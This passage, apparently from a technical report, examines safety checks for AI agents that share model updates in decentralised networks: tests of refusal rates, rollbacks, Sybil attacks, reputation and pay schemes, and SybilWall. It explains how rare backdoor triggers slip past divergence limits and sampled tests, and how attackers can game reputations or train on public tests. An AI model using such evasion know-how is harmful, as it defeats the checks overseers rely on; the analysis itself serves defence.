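An average divergence can also hide a rare trigger. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request with 99% probability, but the updated model refuses it with 1% probability when it contains the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on that request is about 4.5. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, this adds 0.00045 to the average. A harmless shift between two polite wordings, from 50/50 to 60/40 on every request, adds 0.02, about 45 times as much. A limit strict enough to catch the backdoor would therefore also reject a model with this harmless shift.

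An approved change of values also looks like drift from the reference. If a hospital decides that its agent may tell doctors which doses are lethal, somebody has to approve a new reference for that agent. Whoever approves references can change what the agent treats as safe, so the network again has an authority that everyone must trust.

### A shared test of behaviour

Nodes could instead give each new model the same set of requests. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared test into a network without a server, though it tests accuracy, not safety. The public test consists of 5,000 images set aside from CIFAR-10. After each round, at least three nodes independently check whether an update improves accuracy, each on a different part of the test, and the majority decides. The results determine each node's reputation, which sets its weight in later merges. With a fifth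 of the nodes Byzantine, the model reached 72.6% accuracy, within half a percentage point of an earlier method that relies on a central server with its own private data. Jia and colleagues note that open-ended tasks would need another way to judge updates.

Peers could vote using harmful requests instead of images, with refusals as the right answers. There seems to be no published experiment in which peers vote on updates this way. The closest is Chorus, in which nodes pool their tests of an incoming adapter, but those tests check for added refusals, not missing ones.

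A precise test needs many answers. If the true refusal rate is 95%, a test with 1,900 requests has a standard error of half a point, just small enough to detect a fall of one point. A node that tested ten neighbours' updates separately would have to generate and judge 19,000 answers per round, whereas INTELLECT-2's volunteers generated 4,096 for each round of training. Testing only the merged model takes 1,900 answers and also catches models that are safe separately but harmful once merged. However, it doesn't show which neighbour caused the harm.

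The node should compare the result with a fixed floor or the frozen model's score, not with the previous round's score. A decline of 0.1 points per round would go unnoticed from one round to the next but add up to five points after 50 rounds.

Even a large test can miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a word that appears in one request in 10,000, the test's 1,900 requests have only a 17% chance of including it. Even if one does, the extra failure would be hard to notice among the 95 failures already expected at a 95% refusal rate.

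Peers can also train on a public test. Nexus uses a public formula to assign test images to evaluators, which keeps evaluators from picking convenient ones but doesn't stop a sender from training on the whole test. A node that trained on a public set of harmful requests might refuse those and few others. The group could let a few nodes keep the requests secret, which requires everyone else to trust them, or publish each batch after use and have somebody keep writing new ones.

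Agents with different jobs need different tests, so a homework tutor that receives a hospital agent's adapter has to test the merged model against the tutor's own rules.

### Going back to a known version

If a model fails the test, the node can restore a version that passed. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions, mainly to save disk space. One of the two main runs produced a new version about every 22 minutes, so its last five went back less than two hours. That may be enough to undo a crash, but probably not slow drift.

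Gauntlet's design allows a longer history because it stores full copies of the model only occasionally and keeps the merged update from each round. A node can reconstruct later versions from a stored copy by applying the updates in order. Leaving out one bad update wouldn't cleanly remove its effects, because contributors computed all later updates from a model that already contained it.

In a gossip network, each node would have to keep its own earlier versions to roll back to. Adapters take little storage, and the main drawback of rolling back is lost learning. If a node passes its test in round 40 and fails in round 60, it loses 20 rounds of learning, most of it probably harmless. It also has to restore earlier versions of its notes and saved skills, since agents can carry unsafe habits in those. If its neighbours keep the bad version, the next merge can bring the problem back.

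If tests miss a backdoor, a rollback may not remove it, because every saved version could contain it by the time someone notices. Rolling back also undoes legitimate changes. If the hospital approved its new rule in round 50, an agent restored to an earlier round will refuse the doctors again until it relearns the rule.

### One party, many nodes

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many nodes. In an open network, a new identity may require only a new cryptographic key. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that fake identities give an attacker more weight in the merge, because merging rules either count participants or weight them by the amount of data they declare.

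Every breakdown point assumes that an attacker can't create identities at will. With 100 honest nodes that are all linked to one another, the clipping rule CS₊ withstands 24 Byzantine nodes. If new identities take almost no effort to create, the attacker can exceed that limit by adding a 25th. Creating 50 takes little more effort, and no algorithm could guarantee success against that many.

The other checks also depend on identity. Verde works only if at least one trainer is honest. If a client picks two trainers at random from a long list and one party owns 60% of the entries, that party fills both places 36% of the time and can return the same wrong result twice. Similarly, a sender who controls two of three evaluators can decide their vote.

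The number of participants is uncertain. The Covenant-72B paper gives 70 contributors as a lower bound, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the true number could be below 70.

### Registration, reputation and pay

The strongest protection is to control who may join. The system for health records admits only participants in a registry. *LiFeChain* (2025), designed for connected devices that keep learning, requires certificates, which make each identity hard to obtain. The authority that issues them could create fake members, so *LiFeChain* records each new member on a blockchain, and an unusual influx triggers an audit. Controlling membership works for hospitals that already know one another, but it gives up open participation and lets an authority decide again who may join.

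Reputation systems make new identities less useful instead of forbidding them. In Nexus, each node starts with a reputation of 0.5 and must wait 100 cycles before it can coordinate merges or take part in the most important votes. In a test with 300 fake nodes, the network made the right decision about a model 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when voting power depended on computing work and 47.6% when it depended on staked money.

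A patient attacker can still earn a good reputation. Each round, the system multiplies a node's counts of past successes and failures by 0.95, then adds the new result. The node's reputation is the share of successes. After a long perfect record, k failures in a row reduce it to 0.95^k, so a node must fail 14 times in a row before its reputation drops below one half. Those failures count only if the evaluators notice them. An update that improves accuracy but also plants a backdoor counts as a success and raises its sender's reputation.

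Systems that pay contributors can make fake nodes profitable, especially if they also protect privacy. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares pay based on published quality scores with a private version, in which participants prove only that their score exceeds a threshold and everyone who does so receives the same amount. If an attacker has K fake nodes of quality Q_s and there are n honest nodes of average quality Q_h, the attacker's share is K·Q_s/(K·Q_s + n·Q_h) when pay is proportional to quality, and K/(K + n) in the private version. With ten nodes on each side and qualities of 0.5 for the fake nodes and 0.9 for the honest ones, the private version raises the attacker's share from 36% to 50%.

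Some rules make extra identities useless to an attacker. *Game of Coding* (2026) analyses one that depends only on the highest and lowest values that nodes report. An attacker that already controls one of these values gains nothing by adding nodes that report the same value or one between the two. However, the attacker's first identity keeps its full influence, and the rule needs values with a clear order, which written answers don't have.

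### Looking for nodes that are too alike

If a network can't control who joins, it can look for nodes that behave like copies. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) proposes SybilWall, which assumes that one attacker's fake nodes send very similar models because they train on the same data. Each node adds up the models it has received from each neighbour so far, compares these totals, and gives less weight to neighbours whose totals closely resemble another node's. Krum instead favours an update that lies close to several others, and a group of fake nodes can supply such updates.

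An attacker could give each victim only one fake neighbour, so that the victim has no other fake to compare it with. Nodes therefore also pass on signed records of more distant nodes' models, which lets the victim see that its neighbour's model resembles those of fake nodes elsewhere in the network.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested this on image classifiers with 99 honest nodes. When each honest node had four links to fake nodes, Krum, MultiKrum, the median and plain averaging largely failed. SybilWall still worked, as did FoolsGold, the server-based method that SybilWall builds on. When each honest node had one such link, backdoors still spread under SybilWall, but slowly. They suggest stopping the training once the models are accurate enough, before they learn the backdoor, but this isn't an option for agents that keep learning.

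SybilWall works only if fake nodes look more alike than honest ones. An attacker with enough computing power can train each fake node differently. Honest agents that start from the same model and do the same job may also closely resemble one another, and SybilWall could then reduce their influence by mistake.

SybilWall removed much of the benefit of creating fake nodes, and attacks succeeded more often with fewer of them. But a lone attacker can escape detection because no other node sends similar updates. Adding a median to the method made backdoors less successful but also lowered accuracy somewhat.
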